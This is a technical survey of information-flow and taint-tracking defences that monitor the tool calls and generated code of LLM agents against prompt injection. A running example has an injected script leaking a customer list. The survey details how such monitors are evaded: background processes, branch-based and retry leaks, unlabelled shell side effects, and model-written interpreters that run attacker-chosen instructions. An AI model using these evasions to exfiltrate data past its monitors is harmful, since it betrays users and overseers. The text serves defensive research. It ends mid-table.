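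Separate read and write declarations are attractive for commands like `cat status.txt`, which reads one file and writes nothing, but they have to be exact. If a clean-up command only sometimes rewrites `customers.csv`, the file has to appear in both R(f) and W(f). Otherwise the formula could give the customer list a public label even when the command left it unchanged.

Nobody can write the declaration for `python summarise.py` before the script exists. The model could write one along with the script, but if the attacker's page was in its prompt, the declaration would be no more trustworthy than the code.

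### Unknown labels and casts

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, also called APPA, that sits between an agent and its tools and lets a developer leave a contract blank. Each label records the restrictions established so far, as a set of permitted readers and a level of trust, and lists the sources whose labels are still Unknown. When the agent combines data, APPA takes the stricter of the known restrictions and merges the lists of unknown sources. A policy can't accept Unknown as good enough, because it is not a level between trusted and untrusted.

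The agent can keep working with data whose label is unknown. When it reaches a sink whose policy requires the missing label, APPA looks for a cast, a registered procedure in the trusted computing base that assigns a concrete label to an unknown source. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. If no cast applies, or the cast fails, APPA blocks the call and reports that the label was never established.

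Kravchenko and colleagues prove a no-laundering property for casts. If L is the label established so far and c₁ to cₙ are the ceilings of the casts used, then

final label ≤ L ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Their ordering is the reverse of Denning's, so ≤ means "at least as restrictive as" and ∧ combines restrictions. A cast can therefore never loosen a restriction the system has already established. A second part of the proposition is that any check that passes with casts would also have passed if every tool had been fully annotated. This assumes that each cast is sound, meaning that its label is at least as restrictive as the correct one.

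For program output, the guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. A cast that scans `report.txt` for customer records could catch the copying version. But the branching version's report can look the same as one from a harmless script that always adds "Priority: high", so the cast has to label both secret or be wrong about one of them. A low ceiling limits the damage from a bad cast, but if the ceiling allows publication, Policy 1 depends on the cast being correct.

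APPA also checks calls that read and send in one step. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it out. A monitor that checks only the label from before the call would approve the email, because the agent hasn't read anything secret yet. APPA adds the label of the data the tool is declared to read, so it refuses the call before the tool runs. It also checks the actual result of a call before the model can read it.

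An unannotated shell has no declarations, so the first of these checks adds nothing. Unannotated tools run freely until a declared sink requires the missing label, and by then the self-posting script has already sent the customer list. APPA degrades gracefully when a tool's output has no label, but not when it has no description of what the tool does.

The evaluation covers 6,600 episodes with three 2026 models. APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes it guarded. These episodes repeat 44 task designs. In Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks, while two FIDES set-ups completed 36% to 46% and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues configured both FIDES set-ups themselves, and the FIDES policies had no rules for exact recipients or the order of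 steps, which Bench-Corp tests. The gap is therefore partly due to the different policies. Kravchenko and colleagues also build such a product at the company Archestra.

Much of APPA's utility comes from helping a blocked agent find a permitted way to proceed. With one of the three models, removing the suggested remedies cut completion on Bench-Corp to 35.0%, and removing child branches, which read untrusted data in a separate context, cut it to 56.5%. Neither experiment isolates the effect of casts, so they provide little evidence of how well casts would handle the output of arbitrary programs.

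### Working around a restrictive context

Kravchenko and colleagues show that a history's label can become more restrictive at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of possible readers and |T| is the number of trust levels. For a company with 50 readers and two levels, the limit is 51. In practice, one or two such changes often block most of the actions an agent would otherwise take next.

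One approach is to propagate labels less strictly. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model rewrite it from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to tool calls. It uses either a language model as a judge or the agent model's attention patterns to pick out the parts of the history that the next call needs, and masks the rest. If a call still breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user.

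Leaving material out is safer than keeping it and declaring it irrelevant. If the estimate of what is relevant is wrong, the model lacks something it needed and does a worse job, but the omitted text can't directly affect the new response. The choice of what to omit can still reveal a little, because it depends on the full history.

For `summarise.py`, this would help with Policy 2. If the model writes the posting command again from the user's request alone, the address in it is trusted. It would help less with Policy 1, because the label on a script's text doesn't show which files the script will read.

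Prudentia, the planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, keeps the same propagation rules but describes them to the model. Tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool, and the model tracks the label of its context. Before the model expands a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can then either ask the user to endorse the data or accept the untrusted label itself. If it accepts the label, Prudentia expands all the other hidden variables too, since hiding them no longer helps.

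Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall. It needed no interventions on WASP, a second prompt-injection benchmark. The underlying enforcement is unchanged, so a planning mistake takes up the user's time but does not weaken the policy.

With a shell, a planner like this could reduce interruptions under Policy 2 by running its scripts before it reads any web pages, or by asking the user to endorse the partner's page. It has no similar option under Policy 1, because Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification. They think the decision to release private data depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each call that would release it. If the shell's contract is written for the worst case, the user has to approve every report.

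### PACE: provenance and authority

Li and colleagues proved that reviewing a tool in advance is not always enough. Their system, PACE, bases its decisions on two kinds of evidence. The first is a provenance graph of the session. For each proposed call, PACE freezes the arguments and matches them against values from earlier steps. If a path in the graph leads from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, PACE tries to cut the path, usually by blocking the call.

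The second is a list of the call's declared effects, which PACE compares with what the user authorised. PACE derives that authority from the user's request alone, so text the model writes can't extend it. PACE can therefore check the partner's address against the one in the request, instead of treating it as untrusted because the model typed it after reading a web page.

The provenance check is very restrictive by itself. In a test on 1,167 cases, the undefended agent completed 76.8% of the AgentDojo tasks. It completed 13.6% with only the provenance check and 64.6% with only the effect check. Either check alone stopped every attack in that part of the test. The version of PACE that Li and colleagues evaluated can therefore restore a call that the provenance check blocked if the effect check approves it. Their proof that PACE cuts the recorded paths covers a stricter version, which never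 restores such calls.

Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 combinations of attack type and model and tied for the lowest in another 14. It reduced utility by at most three points on the full benchmarks, but on the subset of AgentDyn tasks in the 1,167-case test, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 targets against an undefended agent and on none against PACE.

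The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues say they left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks without any defence. But Li and colleagues tested one of the same models, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded every time.

PACE derives effects from schemas and refuses any operation or argument without one. It therefore blocks a shell that has no schema, which is safe but useless for a coding agent. Giving the shell a schema could be worse, because if the schema describes `run_shell` as taking a string and returning text, PACE can approve the call, and the script's own file reads and network sends never enter the graph. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude hidden secondary effects and calls made inside a tool. PACE also searches arguments for secrets in common encodings such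 as base64, but it misses paraphrases and secrets split into pieces.

### Rules over the history of calls

Some policies concern the order of actions and need no labels. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Dogwood, a language for such rules. It extends Cedar, an earlier policy language that evaluates each request in isolation. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a Dogwood rule can refer to earlier tool calls, their arguments and their outcomes. It can require an approval before a sale, cap a running total, or forbid the agent from contacting outsiders after it has accessed confidential data. The last is Schneider's rule against sending after a file read, applied to tool calls.

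Even simple rules need care when calls overlap. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three because none has finished. If it adds up requests, it refuses the third. AWS's automated analysis for Cedar policies also doesn't cover Dogwood's history conditions.

The history is also limited to a single session and at most the past 24 hours for each rule, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for its managed version. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. If an agent copies the customer list to `notes.txt` in one session and posts `notes.txt` in the next, the second session has no record of the copying, whereas a label on the file would have survived. Sistla and colleagues make the related criticism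 that, without labels on files, a rule has to reconstruct each chain of copies from past events and can follow only a fixed number of steps.

A script can bypass a rule based on the event history within a single session. When the agent runs `python summarise.py`, the history records only a shell call with that command string. It doesn't record that the script read `customers.csv`, so a rule that forbids sending after reading that file never applies. The developer could treat every shell call as reading secret data, but then the agent couldn't post anything after its first shell command.

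AWS has continued to add products that check tool calls. It followed Dogwood with the Dogwood Local Engine. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service announced in December that uses automated reasoning to block calls that violate a company's policies.

### After the program starts

All of these systems run their checks before a tool starts or after it returns. Between those points, `summarise.py` can open files, start other programs and use the network without making another tool call. The call returns the text that the script printed. The status-only and self-posting versions can both print "Report written", and they leave identical copies of `report.txt` on disk.

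A program can also keep running after its call has returned. FIDES models a tool as a function that takes the stored data, changes it and finishes before the agent's next action, but a script can start a background process and exit at once. Suppose the agent runs such a script while there are no secret files on the machine. Even a worst-case contract would then label the output public, and a policy that covers only secrets would allow the call. An hour later the user copies `customers.csv` into the folder, and the background process sends it to the attacker. The monitor doesn't check this transfer because the agent makes no tool call at that moment.

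## Generated code in an interpreter that tracks labels

A check at the tool call does not track how data moves inside `summarise.py`. A label-tracking interpreter does this by running the agent's code itself, attaching a label to every value and updating the labels at each step. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applied this idea to AI agents by running model-written programs in a subset of Python. It stops many leaks in programs that nobody has described in advance, but misses some that later designs catch. All of these designs lose track of data when the program runs code outside the interpreter's language.

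### Two models and one program

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program before any tool has returned anything. A task then goes as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python.
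2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs to make sense of an email or web page, it passes the text to the quarantined model and requires an answer in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value, which record where the data came from and who may receive it. A computed value inherits the restrictions of its inputs.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function for that tool checks the capabilities of the arguments.

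FIDES also hides untrusted text from its planner, but its planner chooses one tool call at a time. A CaMeL program can join strings, loop and branch between calls, and the labels follow the data through those operations.

For the status report, the plan takes the place of `summarise.py`. With made-up tool names, it could be:

```python
page = fetch_page("https://partner.example/layout")
title = ask_quarantined("Which title do partners use?", page)
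status = read_file("status.txt")
report = title + "\n" + status
post("https://partner.example/reports", report)
```

| Value | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `page` | (public, untrusted) | A stranger wrote it |
| `title` | (public, untrusted) | The quarantined model's answer keeps the label of its input |
| `status` | (public, trusted) | The file's own label |
| `report` | (public, untrusted) | Join of `title` and `status` |
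| The posting address | (public, trusted) | The privileged model copied it from the request before anyone fetched the page |

CaMeL allows the post because the report is public, which satisfies Policy 1, and the address is trusted, which satisfies Policy 2. The user does not have to endorse the address, because the model that wrote it has never read the partner's page.

The copying version of the plan would also copy rows from `customers.csv` into `report`, so the report would carry the customer list's restriction and CaMeL would block the post. The self-posting version would need a line sending the customer list to an address taken from the page, and both the list and the address would fail the check. In the branching version, the assignment that adds "Priority: high" runs under a condition that depends on secret data, so CaMeL marks the report secret and blocks the post. The partner can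 still learn one bit from whether a report arrives.

### What the fixed plan stops and what the labels stop

Writing the plan first protects the agent even without labels. An injection in the partner's page can change the value of `title`, but it cannot add a line to a program that is already written. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, measured this effect on the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions, so the fixed plan generally defeats it. In the other 47, the attacker only has to change a value in a call the plan already makes, such as an account number, so the labels have to stop the attack.

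Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on these tasks with two models. With policy checks off, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs. With the checks on, none succeeded in 588. When there was no attacker, turning the checks on reduced the share of tasks CaMeL completed from 67% with one model and 71% with the other to 37.5% with both.

Two of the five successes show how a fixed plan can fail. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a small interpreter, a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The text of the plan was fixed, but whoever wrote the file decided which tools ran. A plan that contains `python summarise.py` has the same weakness if untrusted text can shape the script.

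*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a commentary from a security company, puts CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as a whole at 67%. The rate varies a lot with the tasks and policies. The AgentDyn paper reports 0% on its own benchmark, where tasks often take unexpected turns. A plan written before the first tool call cannot easily handle an unexpected request for a one-time password from a web shop.

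### Two leaks in CaMeL

The first leak is Fenton's skipped assignment. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that the program takes. Garby and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a bank balance, and it also applies to the customer list. A plan could copy the answer to "more than 1,000 customers?" into a variable that still has a public label, then add "Priority: high" to the report if that variable is true. CaMeL would post the report either way, and the partner could read the answer from it. With the simpler branching version, CaMeL at least blocks the report that contains the phrase.

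The second leak occurs outside the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary Python code around CaMeL prompts the privileged model for another program. Whether a policy blocked the first program can depend on a secret, but the next attempt starts with no labels. The loop can therefore extract a 128-bit key in 128 runs, although each run leaks only the one bit that termination-insensitive guarantees permit. Because error messages can carry information, CaMeL censors them before the model reads them. This makes the attack harder but provides no formal guarantee.

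Garby and colleagues read CaMeL's code and found a third fault, in which inserting an untrusted value into a string literal made the result trusted. Tallam and Miller describe a leak through repetition, where a program fetches a harmless page a number of times equal to a secret number, so anyone who can read the web server's log can learn the secret by counting the requests.

These leaks would be hard for an attacker to exploit, because the privileged model normally writes the program before that model has seen any of the attacker's text. They become easier to exploit if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, because CaMeL treats the request as trusted. The privileged model could also write a leaking program by mistake. In both cases, safety depends partly on what the model writes, which the labels were supposed to prevent.

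### The label of generated code

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda also tracks labels on the conversation with the model. It is a small functional programming language in which prompting a model is an ordinary operation. A program can fork a conversation, working on a temporary copy and then returning to the original, or clear it and start again. Each conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to it.

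If the model replies with code, the interpreter runs that code with the program-counter label set to the conversation's label:

conversation has label ℓ ⇒ generated code runs with program-counter label ℓ ⇒ every result has a label at least as restrictive as ℓ

If the model writes the posting code after reading the partner's page, the conversation is already untrusted, so the code runs as untrusted and even an address hardcoded in it is untrusted. A posting tool that requires a trusted recipient rejects that address. If the model writes the same code in a conversation that contains only the user's request, the tool accepts the address.

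This rule closes the gap in FIDES, where a second model could write a script from a hidden page and the planner could then run that script with a trusted command. LLMbda keeps the page's label on the text given to the model, the code the model writes from it, and everything that code computes.

The language also prevents the skipped-assignment leak. Its variables cannot change once defined, so the conversation is the only state a branch can change. The interpreter blocks messages to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret, which applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to prompts.

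### A theorem about every program in the language

Like PACE's definition of a sound gate, the theorem compares probability distributions. Let μ and ν be the distributions of outcomes an observer can see in two runs that differ only in data the observer may not see. Runs that stop early or never finish count as missing probability, so each distribution may sum to less than 1. Garby and colleagues call μ and ν compatible if some third distribution ω is at least as large as both everywhere:

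μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, and the sum of all ω(q) is at most 1

Suppose a program prints "A" in 70% of runs with one secret and 90% with another, and otherwise stops without printing anything. These distributions are compatible because an ω that gives "A" 90% covers both. Now suppose the program always finishes, printing "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% with one secret, and the reverse with the other. Then ω would have to give at least 70% to each output, which adds up to 140%, so the distributions are not compatible and the program leaks.

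The theorem holds for every program in the language and every observer. It guarantees that inputs that differ only in hidden data produce compatible distributions. This includes programs that generate and run code, regardless of what an attacker can get the model to write. For a deterministic model, the property reduces to termination-insensitive noninterference. In general, the distance between the two distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, so the distributions are equal for programs that always finish.

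To prove this, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see. This version never uses hidden data, so it gives the same distribution for both inputs. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its distribution can serve as ω.

The proof is machine-checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and a further theorem connects its behaviour to the mathematical definition. CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

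The theorem assumes that all tools and data sources are part of the program, so it doesn't cover live websites or file systems. It also covers only one program at a time. If an outside harness keeps restarting blocked programs and reacts to each outcome, it can reintroduce CaMeL's retry leak even when the interpreter is correct.

### Endorsement without declassification

Paying a bill that arrived by email requires using an account number from an untrusted source. LLMbda has an `endorse` operation for such cases. It changes only the integrity half of a label:

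label of the endorsed value = program-counter label ⊔ (confidentiality of the value, integrity chosen by the programmer)

Endorsing a secret password marks it as trusted but keeps it secret. A second machine-checked theorem shows that the secrecy guarantee holds whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted inputs and however the program endorses them. There is no such guarantee for integrity, because an endorsed value counts as trusted even if an attacker wrote it.

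The program-counter label limits which code can endorse values. Code that a model wrote from an untrusted page runs as untrusted, so its endorsements have no effect. An attacker could get around this if an earlier step had already endorsed the page, since code written from it would then run as trusted. Garby and colleagues offer a stricter version that marks every endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again. Another version accepts only values from a fixed list, so an attacker choosing among n entries controls at most log₂ n bits. They have not yet proved what these two versions guarantee.

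The design was tested with Randori, an agent written in LLMbda. Randori's retry loop runs the model's draft programs on mock data, using a fake bank account in which payments do nothing and every file contains placeholder text. Errors therefore reveal nothing about the real account. The model then writes a final program, which runs once on the real data.

On the banking tasks, two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs with three models. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file that the attacker has replaced. The planner had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required, and a forged bill in that file gets the same label as a real one. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could not do the task.

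With GPT-5.2 and no attacker, Randori completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 67% for CaMeL without policy checks and 37.5% with them. Part of that gap comes from the policies, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, in a looser form, and lets its planner endorse data. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. The suite has only 16 user tasks, and the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

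### Other designs for branches and retries

Three other systems from 2026 handle the same problems with different languages. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which protects a personal assistant's private data. The model writes a list of numbered instructions, each a tool call or a conditional jump, and GAAP prompts the user before a data item reaches a new recipient. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which the model writes Haskell, a language whose types specify which effects a program can have. ELBA uses LIO, an established Haskell library for information-flow control. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks a complete plan, written as structured data, before any tool runs.

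GAAP, SPA and LIO all avoid the skipped-assignment leak. For each condition, GAAP finds the first later instruction that every path must reach, and taints every instruction on the paths leading to it. If the condition used the customer count, both branches carry the customer list's taint, whichever one runs. SPA likewise checks both branches under the condition's label. LIO keeps one current label for the whole computation. A program must raise that label before testing a secret, and the label stays raised afterward, so it still applies if the program skips an assignment.

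A blocked call is harder to handle, because the agent needs to know what went wrong. In GAAP, the call returns an error that carries the taint of the data that caused the block, and the program continues, so an outsider can't learn one bit from an early stop. SPA rejects a bad plan before reading any of the data it would process. Its decision depends on labels, not contents, and the planner gets no feedback or second attempt. ELBA asks the model to try again only when a program fails to compile, which happens before that program has called any tools. LIO can still stop a running program, so ELBA can still leak one bit through an early stop.

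Agents often need to read something before deciding what to do next. In GAAP, a plan can end by returning selected results to the model, and every call in the next plan inherits the taints of those results. GAAP also keeps a log of past disclosures to carry taints across tasks. If the agent gave an airline the user's passport number last week, GAAP treats the airline's replies this week as possibly containing that number, unless someone has declared otherwise. SPA stores results with their labels and gives later planners only a description of each result.

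ELBA lets generated code call the model again as a subagent. LIO can run that subagent in a separate computation and return its answer as a sealed, labelled value, which leaves the main program's label unchanged. The dual-model pattern is then one use of this general mechanism. The quarantined model can keep its tools, because the labels restrict what it does with them after it has read untrusted data.

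The proofs behind these systems differ in strength. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds when a model writes some of the code. The protection this gives depends on the library, and for labels they rely on existing proofs about LIO. GAAP relies on keeping its language simple, and it guarantees only confidentiality. It has no direct equivalent of Policy 2, although it would prompt the user before the report went to an unfamiliar address.

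### The price in completed tasks

Label checks lowered completion in every system that researchers tested both ways. The models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair, apart from the two Slack rows, which used the same four models:

| System and AgentDojo tasks, no attack | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, Slack | 62–81% | 19–29% |
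| ELBA, Slack | 67–86% | 38–48% |
| SPA, all four suites | 53% | 29% |

SPA reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero, but more than half of its runs ended in a rejected plan, typically because the plan used an untrusted tool result as an argument to a tool that required trusted data. The standard attacks rarely work on current models, so testing with them shows little about how much labels help when a model does obey an attacker.

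Zhou and colleagues tested that case. They changed ELBA so that any subagent that read an injected instruction received it as its only task. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The zero result reflects a manual review of 29 runs that the benchmark had scored wrongly. Under these attacks, the agents completed 40% to 48% of the user's tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without them.

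GAAP's results measure something different, although they look better. It blocked every disclosure attack in its creators' own suite and completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than an undefended agent. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so those tests measure the planning language, not the effect of refusals. GAAP instead places a burden on the user, who had to answer an average of 1.5 questions per task when GAAP saved earlier answers and 3.8 when it did not. One early task required 57.

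### Where the labels stop

A real Python program soon calls a library written in C or starts another program with `subprocess`, and a label-tracking interpreter can't follow values through either.

The interpreter can easily handle native functions that depend only on their arguments and have no side effects. It removes the labels from the arguments, calls the function, and labels the result with the join of all the labels it removed. LLMbda does this for its built-in operations. This method is safe but coarse. In one example, an agent adds an email with a trusted subject and an untrusted recipient to a queue, and the whole entry becomes untrusted.

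A subprocess does not meet those conditions, because it can read files that nobody passed to it and send data without returning anything. LLMbda has no operation for starting one, and its theorem would not cover such an operation. In CaMeL, a developer could offer a shell only as a tool with its own policy function, which brings back the problem of writing a contract for the shell.

By default, GAAP cautiously gives the output of a tool without annotations the taints of all its inputs, plus a new taint for the call itself. If `run_shell` returned a report, GAAP would ask the user whether the output of that call may go to the partner. This still protects the output, although the user would have to guess what it contains. The self-posting script would still send the customer list from inside the tool, where GAAP cannot check what is sent. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for assistants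 with well-defined tools and note that the shell scripts of coding agents are harder to analyse.

In ELBA, the compiler rejects a subprocess call unless the developer has made one available. Haskell has a few functions that hide side effects from the type system, but a restricted mode called Safe Haskell excludes them. ELBA can also represent access to a folder as a value that a program must have to open files there. This avoids the weakness of rules that match command text, which an agent can bypass with `python -c "open('denied.txt').read()"`. If a developer provides a shell, the guarantee depends on the developer's description of it.

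SPA can run each tool in a disposable container with no network, a read-only file system and a time limit. That would stop the self-posting script without analyzing its code. But the container is optional, and the output's label still comes from a policy written in advance. If the container can read `customers.csv`, the policy has to label every output as secret.

Stanley and colleagues also tried ordinary Python with existing taint-analysis tools, but those tools are meant for finding bugs, and their tracking is incomplete. The version of GAAP that uses its own small language also completed more tasks across AgentDojo and AgentDyn than the Python version, and it cost about $81 to run, compared with $127. An undefended agent cost $28 and was more than six times as fast as GAAP.

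None of these systems has results on a coding benchmark, so nobody has measured how a restricted language affects real software work. Models seem to have little trouble learning the language. In ELBA, they needed 0.13 retries per run to produce valid Haskell, and only 7 of 2,688 runs reached the retry limit. However, LLMbda's unfamiliar syntax and lack of error handling caused some failures.

Missing operations are probably a bigger problem. SPA's language has no arithmetic, text templates or user-defined functions, so it cannot express the three-line status script directly. The plan would have to pass the text to the quarantined model or to a special tool. A coding agent also has to install packages, compile code and run tests, all of which start other programs. The labels on each program's results are only as reliable as the contract for the tool that started it.

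## Taint tracking inside ordinary interpreters and binaries

Agents mostly write Python or JavaScript, and their scripts call compiled libraries. Taint tracking can follow data through such programs without anyone rewriting them. It detects most direct copying, even in programs nobody has described beforehand. But most trackers ignore information that passes through a program's branches, so someone who controls the code can use branches to leak data undetected.

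### Shadow memory and propagation rules

A tracker keeps a tag for each piece of data, which is a set of marks such as "customer data" or "from the web". Many trackers store the tags in shadow memory, a separate region that mirrors the program's own memory. Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues (2012), in *libdft*, describe a tracker of that name that can keep one byte of tags for every byte of data. It finds a tag by adding an offset, which it looks up for each 4-kilobyte page of memory:

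address of the tag = address of the data + offset for the data's page

Eight tag bits allow eight kinds of mark. A smaller version uses one bit per byte of data, which adds 12.5% to the memory needed for the data but records only whether a byte is tagged.

Between source and sink, the tracker updates the tags by fixed rules. With t(x) for the tag of x, typical rules are:

| Operation | Tag of the result |
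|---|---|
| `x = 5` | t(x) = ∅, because constants carry no marks |
| `x = y` | t(x) = t(y) |
| `x = y + z`, for numbers | t(x) = t(y) ∪ t(z) |
| Joining two strings | Each character keeps its own tag |
| `x = table[i]` | t(x) = t(table[i]) ∪ t(i) |

Some trackers leave out t(i) from the last rule, so a value looked up through a secret index gets only the tag of the table entry.

Suppose `customers.csv` begins with `Ann,2`, where 2 is Ann's service tier, and a copying version of `summarise.py` contains these five lines:

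```python
row = open("customers.csv").read(5)
name = row[:3]
level = ord(row[4]) - 48
tier = "FSG"[level]
report = tier + ": " + name
```

The third line turns the character `2` into the number 2, and the fourth uses that number to pick G, for gold, from a public table. With S for a secret byte and P for a public one, the tags are:

| Variable | Value | Tags if the index counts | Tags if it does not |
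|---|---|---|---|
| `row` | `Ann,2` | SSSSS | SSSSS |
| `name` | `Ann` | SSS | SSS |
| `level` | 2 | S | S |
| `tier` | `G` | S | P |
| `report` | `G: Ann` | SPPSSS | PPPSSS |

Both trackers block the report because it contains Ann's name. If the script posted only `tier`, the tracker that ignores indexes would not block it, and Ann's service tier would leak.

Programs often use such lookups to convert characters, for example from lower to upper case, so the Android tracker in *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) passes the index's tag to the value read from the table. Enck and colleagues also found that a tracker that ignores indexes loses the tag when a Java program wraps an integer from −128 to 127 in an object, because Java keeps ready-made objects for these integers and uses the number itself to find the right one.

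CPython, the standard Python interpreter, does the same for integers from −5 to 256. When a program loads a value from memory, libdft by default copies the tag of that memory and ignores the tag of the address. If it tracked CPython this way, it would probably lose the tag on Ann's tier in the third line, before the script reached the table.

None of these rules covers the branching version of `summarise.py`. Kemerlis and colleagues left out branches because tracking them often tags far too much data.

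### Trackers built into the language

Perl's taint mode marks values from outside the program, such as command-line arguments and file contents. Expressions that use a marked value usually produce a marked result. Perl stops the program if it tries to use a marked value in a shell command or to choose which file to write. This helps with integrity, as in Policy 2, but not with Policy 1, because Perl doesn't distinguish secret inputs from public ones or check what `print` sends out.

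A Perl program can remove the mark by extracting text with a pattern, on the assumption that the programmer chose a pattern that accepts only safe values. A script written under an attacker's influence could use a pattern that accepts anything. Extensions written in C can also call the operating system directly, bypassing Perl's checks.

JSFlow, an interpreter that Hedin, Bello and Sabelfeld (2016) built and describe in *Information-flow security for JavaScript and its APIs*, tracks much more. It supports all of JavaScript except strict mode. It uses program-counter labels and the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, so it can stop the branching version of a script. When a script looks up an object's property, the result takes on the labels of both the object and the property's name, so JSFlow also tracks lookups through a secret index.

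Hedin and colleagues prove noninterference for a core of the language that includes `eval`, which runs code assembled during execution. That code may be unavailable to an analysis of the program's text, but the interpreter labels it like any other code. This shows that noninterference can be enforced for much of an existing language, although doing so stops some harmless programs.

Native functions need separate models. Hedin and colleagues wrote models for JavaScript's standard library and for the browser functions that scripts use to read and change a page. Simple input-output signatures missed important side effects of the page functions. The same approach could cover a fixed set of Python library functions, but not a function that starts an arbitrary program.

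JSFlow is written in JavaScript, so its interpreter runs inside another JavaScript engine, which makes scripts much slower. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues instead built the tracking into the bytecode interpreter of WebKit, the engine behind the Safari browser. They track both explicit and implicit flows and report only moderate overhead.

### TaintDroid: tracking in a virtual machine

Android apps once ran in a virtual machine called Dalvik. TaintDroid modifies Dalvik to store a 32-bit tag beside each variable, enough for 32 kinds of private data. It keeps only one tag for each string, array or file, so in the example above all six characters of `report` would be marked secret. A file's tag stays with it on disk, and the next app that reads the file inherits the tag.

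TaintDroid doesn't track data inside native code. It lets the phone's own compiled libraries run and tags their results afterwards, either from a handwritten list of flows or by combining the tags of the arguments. This can miss data that a function stores in an object instead of returning. TaintDroid refuses to load native libraries that come with an app, which excluded fewer than 5% of popular free apps in mid-2010. The same rule would stop many Python scripts for data work, because they rely heavily on compiled packages such as NumPy.

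In 2010, Enck and colleagues used TaintDroid to track data in 30 popular Android apps and found that 15 sent the user's location to advertising servers. TaintDroid logged these transfers but did not block them. It produced no false alarms in the study, but the researchers had stopped tracking the SIM card's identifier because its tag spread to unrelated data. The identifier includes a country code that Android puts in many messages, and each message has a single tag, so everything else in those messages was tagged too. A company that tagged its whole customer database as secret could have the same problem if scripts read routine settings from it, such as a currency or time zone.

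### libdft: tracking machine code

libdft works below the level of any programming language. It uses Intel's Pin, a tool that rewrites machine code while a program runs, to insert a tag update before each instruction that moves or combines data. It needs no source code, and it treats an interpreter and a compiled library the same way. The boundary between Python and NumPy would therefore not be a gap in itself.

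The 2012 version of libdft also ignores floating-point and SSE registers. When a program saves data from one of these registers to memory, libdft removes the tag. C libraries often copy large blocks of data through SSE registers, so an ordinary copy of the customer list could silently lose its tag and be treated as public.

By default, libdft also removes tags from data that arrives through a system call, unless the tool's developer has written code to set them. If `summarise.py` wrote `report.txt` and a later command read it, the report would come back untagged. Taint-Exchange extends libdft to carry tags between processes and machines, so developers can close this gap for the channels they know about. Data that arrives through any other channel is treated as untainted.

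Tracking the interpreter's machine code creates another problem for Policy 2. Suppose the tracker marks the text of `summarise.py` as untrusted. CPython runs the script by branching on the script's instructions, and libdft doesn't propagate marks through branches. An attacker's address copied directly from the script would probably keep its mark, but an address chosen by the script's logic might not.

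*TaintDroid* and libdft measured their costs differently. *TaintDroid* reported 14% overhead on a processor benchmark in 2010. The 2014 version reported 18%, or 32% with Android's just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used code into machine code. These last two figures are drops in benchmark score. If the score fell by 32%, the same work would take about 1.5 times as long. On that basis, the published results compare as follows:

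| Tracker and workload | Running time compared with no tracking |
|---|---|
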